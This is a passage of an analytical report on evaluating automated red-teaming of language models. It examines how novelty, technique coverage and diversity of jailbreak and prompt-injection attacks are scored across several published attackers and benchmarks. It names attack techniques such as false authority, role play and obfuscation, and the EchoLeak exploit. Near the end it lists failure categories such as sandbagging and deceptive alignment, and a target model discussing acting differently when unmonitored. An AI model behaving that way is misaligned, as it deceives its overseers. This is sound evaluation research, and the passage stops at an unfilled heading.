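The last row matters most for published claims. An attacker that found nothing new would still get 50 flags, so the number of flagged attacks can't be taken as the number of new ones. The stricter threshold in the second row makes each flag more reliable but misses half of the new attacks.

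Reviewers therefore have to read a flagged attack to confirm that it is new, but flagging means they read 58 attacks instead of 1,000. They should see each one next to its closest known failures, which will make many false flags obvious. Even the eight new attacks may be eight wordings of one idea, or a recombination of known techniques.

### Whether distance can stand in for mechanism

Novelty should depend on how an attack works, but this procedure relies on embedding distance, which measures how similarly a particular encoder represents two texts. A known role-play attack could exceed the threshold when translated into a language missing from the corpus, while a new trick written in the style of an old jailbreak could stay well below it. The weak agreement that Damianakis and Psounis found between embedding clusters and technique labels suggests that such errors are common.

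The usual reply is that the alternative, having people label every attack by family, is slow and inconsistent. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* calls expert evaluation costly and hard to scale even for the simpler question of whether an attack succeeded. Hawkins and colleagues used 15 jailbreak patterns, two of which had the same description, and cite other researchers who counted 10 patterns or 21 categories. Their classifiers, which labelled the remaining prompts, were only a little over 80% accurate, and only five of the 15 patterns had enough examples to test.

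Both points are right, but the reply justifies using distance only to decide which attacks to read first. Two people can independently label 58 flagged attacks in a day or so and discuss any disagreements. Their labels should then determine which attacks count as new, whatever the distances were.

The objection still applies to the attacks that nobody reads. In the example, two new attacks are among the 942 that the program didn't flag, and reading a random 100 of those gives only about a 20% chance of finding at least one. A better check is a second filter that makes different mistakes, such as a model that labels each attack with a technique from a taxonomy and flags any that fit none. The distance threshold might miss an attack that uses a new trick in familiar wording, but the second filter could still flag it because it matches no known technique.

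## Deciding whether a new attack is a new kind or a recombination

An attack can differ greatly from every known prompt and still consist entirely of known parts. Suppose a corpus contains role-play attacks and attacks that falsely claim authority, but none that does both. A prompt that combines them may well be flagged as new. A reviewer who has confirmed that the attack is missing from the corpus still has to decide how much of it is new.

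### Three grades of novelty

| Grade | What the corpus already contains |
|---|---|
| New wording | A known attack that uses all of the same constructions |
| New combination | Every construction in the attack, but no known attack that uses them all |
| New construction | Only some of the attack's constructions, or none |

Whether an attack counts as a new kind or a recombination depends on how finely the reviewer divides constructions. Damianakis and Psounis argue that the attacks people most often propose as new all fit inside the six PIATLAS classes. For example, they treat a conversation that escalates gradually as a known persuasion technique, commitment, spread over several turns. They classify both prompts padded with many invented exchanges and forged records of the model's reasoning as fabricated dialogue. That is defensible at the level of classes, but a defender whose filter catches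 a prompt with one fake exchange and misses a prompt with a hundred would probably want a finer distinction.

Their conditions for adding a technique work fairly well as a checklist for the third grade. The construction must be visible in the text, and it must change the part of the text that its class describes without changing the request or the delivery. It must also act on the model, not on a human reader or a detector, and no existing technique in the class may cover it. The conditions exclude new delivery tricks by design, so the reviewer should record these separately.

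New combinations are easy to produce. The 34 techniques in PIATLAS form 5,984 possible groups of three and 46,376 groups of four, while the 4,663 curated templates contain only 631 distinct combinations of any size. These figures don't give the exact number of groups missing from the templates, because a large combination contains several smaller groups. Still, an attacker who picked techniques at random would probably soon reach a group that no template contains.

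A reviewer can filter out the trivial cases by testing the parts separately. Suppose role play alone succeeds in 5% of attempts, encoding alone in 5%, and the two together in 60%. If the parts worked independently, the combination would succeed in about 10% of attempts (1 − 0.95²), so most of its success comes from combining them. If role play alone had succeeded in 60% of attempts, adding the encoding would not have raised the success rate.

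### The Déjà Vu hypothesis

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks are largely recombinations of skills from earlier ones. A skill is roughly what this report calls a construction. One of its examples is pretending to have an academic purpose, which appears both in a set of persuasion attacks and in AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* used an automated pipeline to extract 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, according to its project page. Each published example shows a plain harmful request, the jailbreak made from it, and skills the pipeline identified in the jailbreak. Many of the skills are near-duplicates, so the next step compresses them into a dictionary of about 397 "primitives", each with a name, definition and example.

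To test the hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tried to reconstruct the skills in later attacks from it. The reconstructions used five to seven primitives on average. As they built the dictionary from more attacks, a score for how well its primitives explained the later skills rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5. They interpret the plateau as a sign of diminishing novelty.

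The project page gives the compression as about 35-fold, but 16,901 divided by 397 is about 43. The figures would agree if the dictionary were built only from the roughly 13,900 skills from before the cutoff.

### How sparse reconstruction works

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, adapt the method to prompt injection and give the formulas. A language model first describes how each injection presents the attacker's request. An encoder turns each description into a vector, scaled to length one. Let X be the matrix of these vectors, V the matrix of primitives and A the weights that rebuild X from V. The program chooses V and A to minimise:

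½ |X − VA|² + α × (sum of the absolute values of A)

Each primitive has a length of at most one. The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Near-duplicate descriptions then share primitives, and an attack that mixes two strategies can use the primitives for both. The program names each primitive by having a language model summarise the five descriptions that contribute most to it.

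For a new attack with vector x, the program keeps V fixed and looks for weights z that minimise:

½ |x − Vz|² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of z)

Remainder(x) = |x − Vz|

The remainder is the part of the attack that the known primitives don't account for, so it can serve as a novelty score. Suppose the dictionary has two primitives, role play at (1, 0, 0) and false authority at (0, 1, 0), and the only known attacks lie at those points. Attack P is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and attack Q is at (0.8, 0, 0.6). With λ = 0.1, the best weights for P are 0.7 on role play and 0.5 on false authority. For Q, they are 0.7 and 0.

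| | Distance to closest known attack | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| P: role play with false authority | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Q: role play with something unknown | 0.63 | 0.61 |

A nearest-neighbour score can't distinguish P from Q, but the remainder can. Even P has a small remainder, because the penalty shrinks its weights.

Rewording an attack can also leave a remainder. If the encoder had placed a reworded role-play attack at (0.96, 0, 0.28), its remainder would be 0.30, twice that of P, even though its construction is old. This is a good reason to embed a description of the strategy instead of the attack's text, as He and colleagues do.

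*Adversarial Déjà Vu* takes its score from a judge model rather than from the length of the remainder. The judge receives the attack, its description, and the descriptions of the five primitives with the largest absolute weights. Using the paper's rubric, it scores from 1 to 5 how completely those primitives explain the attack's critical components.

Novelty = 1 − (score − 1) / 4

A score of 5 gives a novelty of 0, and a score of 1 gives a novelty of 1. He and colleagues use this novelty value to reward an attacker model during training. Every 50 steps they relearn the dictionary, adding the successful attacks that scored 1 or 2, so the attacker gets a smaller reward for repeating them.

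Selecting by absolute weight can pick out a technique that the attack doesn't use. An attack at (0.8, −0.6, 0) has the same small remainder as P, but its weight on false authority is negative. This means false authority is subtracted from role play, which is not evidence that the attack uses false authority. The judge may catch this mistake, but a tester who relies on the remainder alone should allow only positive weights.

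### Whether an explained attack is an old one

A high explanation score supports the Déjà Vu hypothesis only if a truly new construction would have scored low, which is doubtful for several reasons.

One is the size of the dictionary. Adding a primitive can never increase the smallest possible remainder, so explanations tend to improve as a dictionary grows, even if the new primitives have little to do with the attack. In the example, adding (0, 0, 1) would let the program rebuild Q exactly. Using only a few primitives at a time limits this effect, but there are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, and the program can still choose a set that fits well.

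Descriptions of attacks also resemble one another, because they all describe someone trying to get a model to comply. If every description has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the average description, a single primitive pointing in the average direction accounts for 49% of the squared length of each one, including the description of a new construction.

The language models that write and judge the descriptions are another concern. A model that has seen many role-play attacks may describe an unfamiliar attack as role play and leave out the part that made it work. This is more of a concern in He et al., where the model that describes strategies has only 1.7 billion parameters. Their judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, also sees the original attack and could detect an omission. But it could also accept a primitive so general that it fits almost any attack, such as "makes the request look legitimate".

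He et al. found some evidence that the score responds to changes in the attacks. They scored attacks from five successive phases of training against a fixed dictionary and rescaled the scores to 0–1. When they rewarded the attacker only for success, the average explanation score rose from 0.797 to 0.860. When they also rewarded novelty, it fell from 0.777 to 0.659. So the judge doesn't score everything alike, though an attacker trained to lower this kind of score may partly have learned to write attacks that are hard to describe.

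The average of 4.3 to 4.4 is also compatible with considerable novelty. If 84% of skills scored 5 and 16% scored 1, the average would be 4.36, but about one skill in six would be completely unexplained. The share of low scores is therefore a better indicator of new constructions than the average.

The sample is also narrow. The later attacks come from papers published within about three and a half months of the cutoff, so the work behind them may have overlapped with work on the earlier papers and drawn on the same literature. The 32 papers supply more than 500 skills each on average, so there are far fewer than 16,901 independent cases. Researchers also tend to publish attacks they can automate and explain, and criminals who find new attacks have little reason to publish them.

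Attackers outside the literature seem to behave differently. Damianakis and Psounis compared curated benchmark templates with a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition templates and 5% of the curated ones, and structural spoofing in 76% and 35%. This is only one competition, and because the labels came from a fixed list, the comparison can't show whether the participants invented anything. But a dictionary learned from curated attacks would underrepresent the techniques these attackers used most.

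Two comparisons would make an explanation score much easier to interpret. The first is to leave one attack family out of the dictionary, as when setting a novelty threshold, and check that its score drops sharply. The second is to score descriptions of something that isn't an attack, such as ways of writing an advertisement. If these also score about 4 out of 5, a score of 4.3 for new jailbreaks is little evidence that they only recombine known attacks.

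The evidence so far suggests that recombination is common, which few people in the field would dispute. The evidence that new attacks are largely recombinations seems weaker.

### What training results add

If new attacks reuse old skills, a model trained on many combinations of those skills should resist attacks it has never seen. Dabas and colleagues tested this by training models on jailbreaks composed from their primitives, such as a request for executable code wrapped in a story that lends it authority. They report that the models resisted unseen attacks substantially better, including attacks spread over several turns, and still refused few harmless requests. The low refusal rate matters because a model can also resist new attacks by refusing more of everything.

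They also report that widening the range of skills is key, not just adding more data. Damianakis and Psounis describe the finding as better robustness with wider skill coverage at a fixed training size. Holding the size fixed is the right design because a wider training set is usually also larger. The result supports the hypothesis without relying on a judge's explanation scores, although varied training might also make a model warier in general.

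Damianakis and Psounis cite a rise from 25.7% to 30.7% in one unseen attack family's success rate as evidence for coverage. The rise comes from an experiment by He and colleagues, who added attacks generated by Wen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method to a training set of fixed attacks, then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. The generated attacks clustered on two templates, and the rise amounts to about 21 of 420 cases.

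This is weaker evidence than the citation suggests. The 25.7% success rate was measured against a model with no defensive training, rather than one trained only on the fixed attacks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the clustered attacks from that of the rest of the training. He and colleagues also held out four other families, and the average success rate across all five fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

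That average slightly overstates the improvement, because the two templates on which the generated attacks clustered are among the five held-out families. Part of the improvement may therefore come from attacks that resembled the training data. The experiment suggests that narrow training can help against most attacks while leaving, or even widening, a gap against others.

A second experiment compares the attacker with and without the novelty reward. He and colleagues trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it on another held-out attack family. Without the reward, that family's success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the fifth. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. Most of that fall reflects the much higher starting rate, and the two versions ended only five points apart.

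A comparison with Meta SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on a narrower set of attacks, suggests that breadth may matter most against attackers that adapt to the defence. On the Qwen model, these attackers succeeded in 12.5% of cases against Meta SecAlign and 2.9% against the new defence. The five held-out families succeeded in 3.5% and 2.9% of cases, respectively. The two defences also differ in how they train the model to reason, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the wider range of attacks.

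### Whether a new combination should count as novel

The case for counting new combinations is that defenders fail to stop them. EchoLeak, disclosed in 2025, was an email attack that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Damianakis and Psounis describe its text as an instruction worded to get past a classifier, combined with a pretext for complying. Both were familiar types, but a defender who dismissed the attack as a recombination would have missed a working exploit. Damianakis and Psounis needed no more than three classes to describe any of the thirteen incidents they examined, so a tester who counts only new constructions might report nothing new for any of them.

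The argument against counting every new combination of known techniques as a new kind of attack is that there are too many combinations. An attacker with 34 techniques can form 5,984 groups of three without finding a new way to influence a model. Counting them all would reward persistence, and would make a test set look more original the more finely its author divided the techniques. A defence that blocks a technique wherever it appears might also stop every combination that depends on it.

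Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. A team choosing attacks for training should care about a combination that beats a target that resists its parts, because it reveals a weakness the parts didn't, while a team maintaining a taxonomy only needs to add new constructions. The tester can serve both teams by counting new combinations and new constructions separately, and by counting a combination only when tests of its parts alone show that its success depends on combining them.

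A reworded attack deserves its own count if the target resisted the original. A paraphrase that gets past a defence shows that the defence recognised the old phrasing, not the attack's construction. That failure is useful to know about, but it is specific to that defence, and another target may respond the same way to both wordings.

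## Comparing red-teaming methods on more than one score

Testers often have to choose between attackers, and the one that leads on one score may do poorly on another. To find out why, they need to rule out differences caused by the comparison itself, such as one attacker having supplied more successful attacks than the others.

### A procedure for comparing attackers

The tester runs every attacker on the same scenarios against the same target and records each one's ASR at a stated budget. Comparing coverage and diversity takes four more steps:

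1. Draw the same number of successes from each attacker.
2. Repeat the draw at random many times and average the scores.
3. Label all the successes by one procedure that doesn't reveal which attacker wrote them.
4. Add a diversity score that doesn't use the taxonomy.

The first step is needed because coverage grows with the number of successes. Li and colleagues found that generating more attacks kept adding new combinations of risk and strategy. Suppose two attackers use the same techniques at the same rates, and each of ten rare techniques appears in 1% of their successes. The attacker with 700 successes will almost certainly have used all ten, while the one with 100 will have used 6.3 on average.

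Averaging over random draws removes the luck of a single draw. For coverage, the tester can calculate the average exactly. If m of an attacker's N successes use a technique, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then:

Chance that k random successes include the technique = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

The average number of techniques covered is the sum of these chances over all techniques, so rare techniques add little to it. For example, an attacker that succeeded 700 times, using ten techniques often and ten others once each, has covered 20 techniques but averages only 11.4 in draws of 100 successes. The tester should also report the total, since a technique that worked once is still a way to break the target.

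*JPRO* (2025), which tests attacks on models that accept images, averages the embedding distances between each method's first five successful attacks rather than a random sample of them. The first successes may not be typical, because an attacker that tries its strategies in a fixed order will succeed first with those at the top of its list. *JPRO* also counts the attempts each method needs to find five sufficiently different attacks. This count is useful for planning a budget, but it can improve either because the attacks became more varied or because more of them succeeded.

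Labelling all attacks with the same procedure prevents an attacker from raising its coverage score by giving its strategies more names. An attacker built from a taxonomy also has an advantage when coverage is scored with that taxonomy, and the diversity score guards against this.

Even a score without a taxonomy can reflect something other than how the attacks work, such as their length. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* describes a check that sorts pairs of attacks into three bands by average length and compares the attackers' distances within each band. If one attacker is more diverse only when short and long attacks are pooled, length probably explains the difference.

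### AutoPI and three other attackers

Damianakis and Psounis follow these four steps in comparing AutoPI with three other attackers. The main comparison uses the 949 scenarios in AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target:

- PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack and then draws on it.
- CtH, short for Climbing the Hill, is a language model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets.
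- AutoDojo uses a language model to optimise injections that can be reused across scenarios. It doesn't support AgentDojo's largest suite, which holds 560 of the 949 scenarios.
- AutoPI runs in three versions, which all begin with the benchmark's own fixed injection, the seed. The plain sweep then tries each of the 132 sub-techniques once. The full sweep also makes three revisions of each failed attempt. The seed variant skips the taxonomy and rewrites the seed up to 600 times.

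The first column of results in the table counts the techniques found in all of an attacker's labelled successes. The next three columns use 98 successes each.

| Attacker | Techniques, all successes | Techniques | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score | ASR by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 | 57.3% |
| CtH | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 | Three suites only |
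| AutoPI, plain sweep | 26 | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 | 24.4% |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, seed variant | 20 | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 | 68.2% |

For the ASR column, each attacker could use only as much compute as the full sweep, including any training. Attempts differ so much in the compute they need that this limit allows 529 per scenario for the full sweep, 41 for CtH and 32 for PIMiner. The plain sweep and the seed variant used less compute than the limit allowed. The coverage and diversity columns come from longer runs of the other three attackers, which if anything helps them. On the three suites AutoDojo supports, its ASR was 62.2%, compared with 96.9% for CtH and 73.6% for the full sweep.

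#### Success rate and coverage

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but it used only 21 of the 34 techniques in PIATLAS, compared with 31 for the full sweep. Over 99% of CtH's successful attacks included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. CtH is more useful for measuring how often an attacker gets through, but the full sweep is probably better for collecting varied training data.

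Attackers with the same total coverage can also differ when compared at equal sample sizes. CtH and AutoDojo both reached 21 techniques, but CtH had 788 labelled successes and AutoDojo about 240. At 98 successes each, AutoDojo covers 18.9 techniques and CtH covers 16.5.

#### Coverage and diversity

AutoDojo covers more techniques than AutoPI's seed variant, but its successes are less diverse. At 98 successes each, AutoDojo covers 18.9 techniques with a Vendi score of 3.4, while the seed variant covers 14.9 with a score of 8.0. A score of 3.4 means that AutoDojo's 98 successes are about as varied as three or four unrelated texts.

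This is probably because AutoDojo reuses much the same text in many scenarios, and that text combines several techniques. Five techniques each appear in at least 76% of its successful attacks. The seed variant's wording varies more, but 99% of its successful attacks keep at least one of the seed's techniques. A defender who trained on AutoDojo's attacks would see more techniques but might learn only to recognise a few texts.

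The two diversity scores also rank these methods differently. The plain sweep has a higher mean distance than the seed variant (0.43 against 0.41) but a lower Vendi score (6.7 against 8.0). Copies of the seed probably explain this, because they lower the Vendi score much more than the mean distance. The seed alone broke 98 scenarios, and AutoPI stops at the first success, so 98 of the plain sweep's 230 successes (43%) are the same text once the attacker's goal is masked. In the seed variant's larger set, the share is about 15%.

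#### Two encoders, two rankings

Damianakis and Psounis calculated the distances in the table with an encoder instructed to represent an injection's rhetorical strategy. With this encoder, the full sweep had the highest mean distance and tied with PIMiner on the Vendi score. When they repeated the analysis with a second encoder and no instruction, PIMiner came first on both, with a mean distance of 0.53 and a Vendi score of 13.9. CtH rose from well behind the full sweep to roughly level with it.

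CtH's successful injections have a median length of 219 words, against 31 for the sweep's. The second encoder may be picking up varied detail around the same claim of authority. If so, the first encoder is better for comparing constructions. But the main evidence that instructing an encoder helps is that its clusters then match the PIATLAS labels more closely. Choosing an encoder for that reason makes the check depend on the taxonomy, when it was meant to be independent of it.

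A tester should report results from both encoders and treat a ranking that changes between them as unsettled. AutoDojo ranks last under both encoders among the attackers that adapt to the target, so its last place is better supported than any claim about which attacker ranks first.

#### The authors' stake in the measure

Damianakis and Psounis wrote the PIATLAS taxonomy, built AutoPI to sweep it, and then used the same taxonomy to score AutoPI against other methods. They acknowledge that this could be circular, so they report coverage at equal sample size and embedding scores. Only the embedding scores address the circularity, because coverage at equal sample size still uses PIATLAS.

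Their strongest evidence comes from the scenarios that the seed didn't break. With 132 successes each, the full sweep covers 26.0 techniques and PIMiner 20.8. Both sweeps also lead on mean distance and the Vendi score with either encoder. Leaving out the seed's successes is reasonable, since AutoPI didn't write that text. However, it also removes the duplicates that lowered AutoPI's diversity, and anyone who runs AutoPI with its seed will get those duplicates. Relabeling the released attacks with someone else's taxonomy would be a more independent test.

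#### When equal sample size isn't enough

The order of technique counts reverses on a second benchmark, IPI Arena. Because IPI Arena has only 41 scenarios, Damianakis and Psounis compare the attackers at eight successes each. PIMiner covers 16.9 techniques, CtH 13.5 and the full sweep 8.8.

The difference comes largely from how many techniques each injection combines. PIMiner injections there average 5.2 technique labels and full-sweep injections 1.6, so PIMiner collects more labels from any small sample. PIMiner also led on AgentDojo, by 14.3 labels to 10.1, when Damianakis and Psounis cut the samples to eight successes. The full sweep led only in samples of 60 or more successes.

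Which of two attackers ranks higher can depend on the sample size, even when the same number of successful attacks is sampled from each. A tester can avoid choosing a size that favors one attacker by plotting the number of techniques against the number of successes sampled. It helps to leave very weak attackers out of this comparison, because the shared sample can't be larger than the smallest number of successes any attacker has.

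IPI Arena also shows how prior exposure can affect a ranking by ASR. PIMiner broke 16 of the 41 scenarios and the full sweep broke 14, but PIMiner had built its library on 20 of the 41. On the 21 scenarios it had not seen, PIMiner broke 9 and the full sweep broke 10. These gaps are too small to establish which attacker is better, but the tester should still report results on unseen scenarios separately.

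#### What technique counts leave out

None of these technique counts measures novelty. PIATLAS listed all 34 techniques before the experiment began, and AutoPI gives its attacker model a definition of each one it should use. An attacker could therefore succeed with all 34 without finding a new family.

### ASPIRE's count of vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* compares two ways of searching for prompt injections, used separately and together. Each test combines a consequence the attacker wants, an injection method and an environment where the injected text sits, such as a calendar. The explore component looks for consequences that no test has yet achieved. The exploit component revises attacks that nearly worked and checks whether a working attack also succeeds elsewhere. Each distinct combination that succeeds at least once counts as one vulnerability.

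| Search | ASR by test | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search had a slightly higher attack success rate than the explore-only search but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. A tester who looked only at attack success rate would have chosen the exploit-only search.

The advantage of using both components is harder to judge. Each can propose eight tests in each of eight rounds, for a total of 128 between them. If a component working alone was still limited to 64, part of the rise from 81 vulnerabilities to 96 could come from running more tests. The last row also seems to mix figures for one benchmark with figures for two. The 52.4% ASR is for AgentDojo alone, but the tool counts reported with the 96 vulnerabilities match the combined totals for AgentDojo and a second benchmark,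 AgentDyn, where the ASR was 37.8%.

*ASPIRE* calls the number of distinct vulnerabilities a coverage metric, but that number has no denominator. The successful tests involved 43 consequences, six methods and 40 environments, which could form 10,320 combinations. The 96 vulnerabilities would be less than 1% of those, but that percentage would mean little because many of the combinations are impossible. The attacker also proposes new consequences as it searches, so the set of possible combinations isn't fixed in advance. Splitting one consequence into two could raise the count without any new attack.

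The same paper does give totals for other results. The successful attacks involved 60 of the 61 tools through which the agents read outside content, and 52 of the 90 tools with which they act (58%). These results support a claim of near-complete coverage of the ways into the agents, but not of what an attacker can make them do. Coverage still depends on which list is used as the total, and the paper counts 27 environments in total in this analysis but reports successes in 40 in another.

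The same scores can be used to compare defences, and again the ranking depends on the score.

| Defence | ASR on AgentDojo | ASR on AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON left the fewest distinct vulnerabilities. All six injection methods still worked against every defence. The vulnerability counts come from unequal numbers of successful attacks, so a defence can lower its count by stopping some attacks of every kind. The gap between 78 and 84 is also small enough that a repeat run might reverse it.

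Measured diversity depended on whether the labels described an attack's method or its consequences. Across four attacker models, normalised entropy over methods stayed between 0.765 and 0.794, while entropy over consequences ranged from 0.593 to 0.903. Comparing only the methods would not have shown that one attacker model kept causing the same few kinds of harm.

### Jailbreak-Zero's trade-offs

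Hu and colleagues built Jailbreak-Zero to let testers choose which score to favour. A policy and language pair counts as covered if more than 10% of the prompts yield distinct successes. To measure diversity, they cluster the embeddings of up to 1,000 successes from each pair, count each cluster as a topic, and average the number of topics over all pairs. A third score, fidelity, is higher when the prompts resemble what real users write.

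The experiments below use 14 policies in English, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. For each policy, the attacker model wrote 20,000 prompts, and a prompt succeeded only if the judge called all five sampled replies unsafe.

| Attacker | Coverage | Average ASR | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid the topics of earlier successes | 57.1% | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
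| Trained on randomly chosen successes | 92.9% | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes with near-duplicates removed | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| As above, with extra training for fidelity | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Training on randomly chosen successes more than doubled the ASR but reduced the number of topics. Removing near-duplicates from the training data then nearly doubled the number of topics but lowered the ASR by 3.7 points. For someone collecting data for safety training, the extra topics seem worth the lower ASR.

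The last attacker in the table beats the untrained one on all four scores. The trade-off therefore applies among attackers with similar training, and a better-trained attacker can still improve on every score. The fall in coverage from 92.9% to 85.9% is also smaller than it looks, because with 14 policies it means that one policy dropped below the 10% threshold.

The diversity scores come from samples of different sizes. If fewer than 5% of the 20,000 prompts succeed for a policy, there are fewer than 1,000 successes to cluster, and a smaller sample will usually contain fewer topics. This also makes another experiment harder to interpret, in which Hu and colleagues trained the target to refuse the attacks it had failed on. After two rounds, the untrained attacker's ASR had fallen from 21.1% to 13.7% and its topics from 196 to 165. The number of topics may have fallen because the remaining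 successes were less varied, or only because there were fewer of them.

They also state that the diversity score is the same for every target because the generated prompts are the same. That would be true if the score covered all attempts, but their definition includes only successful prompts. Different prompts succeed against different targets, so the score should be recalculated for each target.

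*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* tracks the trade-off between attack success and diversity during training. In three runs, the attacker was rewarded only for success, while the researchers repeatedly trained the defending model to resist its attacks. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, so sample sizes were close to equal throughout. By the end, the mean distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to 61% to 63% of its starting value, while the first-attempt success rate against the original defending model had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

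In two of the runs, diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before it fell. A comparison after one or two updates would have suggested that training for success makes attacks more varied. Anyone comparing trained attackers should therefore state how long each one trained, and preferably show scores from several points during training.

### A comparison that includes novelty

CtH, ASPIRE's exploit-only search and the first trained version of Jailbreak-Zero all gained success but lost breadth. This is good evidence that rewarding success alone narrows the range of attacks an attacker produces. It is weaker evidence that success and breadth must conflict, because ASPIRE's combined search and Jailbreak-Zero's later versions did better on both than simpler attackers.

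None of the three comparisons scores novelty against an outside corpus. *ASPIRE* describes some of its findings as novel, including an injection hidden in the title of a Slack channel, but its explore component looks for what is new within its own search. Wei and colleagues come closest to measuring all three properties. They report coverage and novel attack patterns, but they treat diversity as a minimum that the search must meet, so it isn't a result that readers can use to compare attackers.

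Much of the material for a fuller comparison already exists. Damianakis and Psounis have released AutoPI's attacks, and the templates they labelled for PIATLAS could serve as the reference corpus. Someone who also had the other attackers' successful attacks could score every attacker's novelty against that corpus. The full sweep might do worse on novelty than on coverage, since its attacker model worked from descriptions of known techniques. PIMiner and CtH could also score low on novelty if their training led them to attacks that had already been published.

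## Checking a published claim about a test set

When a developer calls a test set diverse, comprehensive or novel, most readers can judge the claim only from the published document. They can still learn a lot by asking what the developer counted and what the tests were compared with.

### Questions to ask

- Which tests does the score count, all attempts or only successes, and how many of each are there?
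- Who or what decided that a test succeeded? Who labelled the tests, and did they know which attacker wrote each one?
- For diversity, which distance did the authors use, and what did they mask first?
- For coverage, which list of categories did they use, in which version, and how many successes does it take to fill a category?
- For novelty, which corpus did they compare the tests with, what was its cutoff date, and who confirmed that a test was new?
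- What would the result be under another reasonable choice, such as a second encoder, a finer list or a stricter rule for filling a category?

Calling a test set "comprehensive" is a claim about coverage, so nobody can check it without the list of categories. Readers can sometimes answer the last question from published counts, without seeing the tests.

### Wei and colleagues' 47 vulnerabilities

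Wei and colleagues' December 2025 paper is a good one to check because they report diversity, coverage and novelty separately. Their program starts from curated seed prompts, has a language model write and mutate attacks, and runs them against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They claim 47 validated vulnerabilities, full coverage of six categories and 12 novel attack patterns.

#### Which tests they count

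The 47 vulnerabilities are successes that experts validated, but the number of attempts is less clear. The search had a limit of 1,000 prompts, and the reported search efficiency of 4.7 matches 47 successes per 1,000 prompts. However, one plot shows the search running for 20 hours, and at the reported speed of 120 prompts a minute, 1,000 prompts would take about eight minutes. The limit may apply only to the prompts that the search kept. If so, the paper doesn't report how many prompts the search tried, even though its comparison with other methods depends on equal query budgets.

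#### What full coverage means here

The six categories are reward hacking (satisfying a metric without doing the task), deceptive alignment (signs of concealed aims), data exfiltration, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), inappropriate tool use and chain-of-thought manipulation (plausible but misleading reasoning). The coverage formula is:

Coverage(A) = (number of categories j in which max Vⱼ(p) > τⱼ) / 6

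The maximum runs over the prompts p in the set A. Vⱼ(p) is a detector's score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the reply to p shows a failure of category j, and τⱼ is the threshold for that category. The detector combines keyword matches, similarity to reference failure patterns, and behavioural signs such as unusual length or hedging.

The formula uses the detector's score, not the experts' verdict, so false alarms alone could make every category count as covered. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies in each category would almost certainly produce this result across 1,000 prompts. However, Wei and colleagues also report at least five validated vulnerabilities in each category for their method, so its full coverage doesn't depend on false alarms.

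Those counts also show what happens under stricter rules. AdvPrompter, in the table below, is an earlier automated attacker.

| Method | Vulnerabilities | Categories with at least 1 | At least 3 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Manual experts | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Templates | 18 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| AdvPrompter | 23 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Wei and colleagues | 47 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

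If one success is enough to cover a category, as in the formula, templates and AdvPrompter also cover every category. If five successes are required, the new method is far ahead, but a stricter rule favours whichever method has the most successes. Random draws of 12 from the new method's 47 successes would cover 5.4 categories on average, compared with 5 for the manual experts' 12. Draws of 18 would cover 5.8, compared with 6 for templates. The counts are good evidence that the new method finds more failures, but not that it spreads them more widely across categories.

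Six broad categories are useful for spotting a gap. The manual experts, for example, found no chain-of-thought manipulation, so they would know where to look next. Finding failures in all six categories is less informative, partly because the categories describe failures rather than attacks. Wei and colleagues treat prompt injection and role play as ways of triggering any of the six, so an attacker could in principle cover them all with role play alone.

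A broad category can also include failures that are less serious than its name suggests. In the paper's example of data exfiltration, the target invented realistic personal details, which Wei and colleagues consider relevant even if the details can't be traced to training data. In their example of deceptive alignment, the target discussed behaving differently when unmonitored, and they rightly decline to infer hidden intent from one transcript. Someone who saw only "6/6" might think the target had leaked real data and concealed its goals.

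#### How they decided novelty

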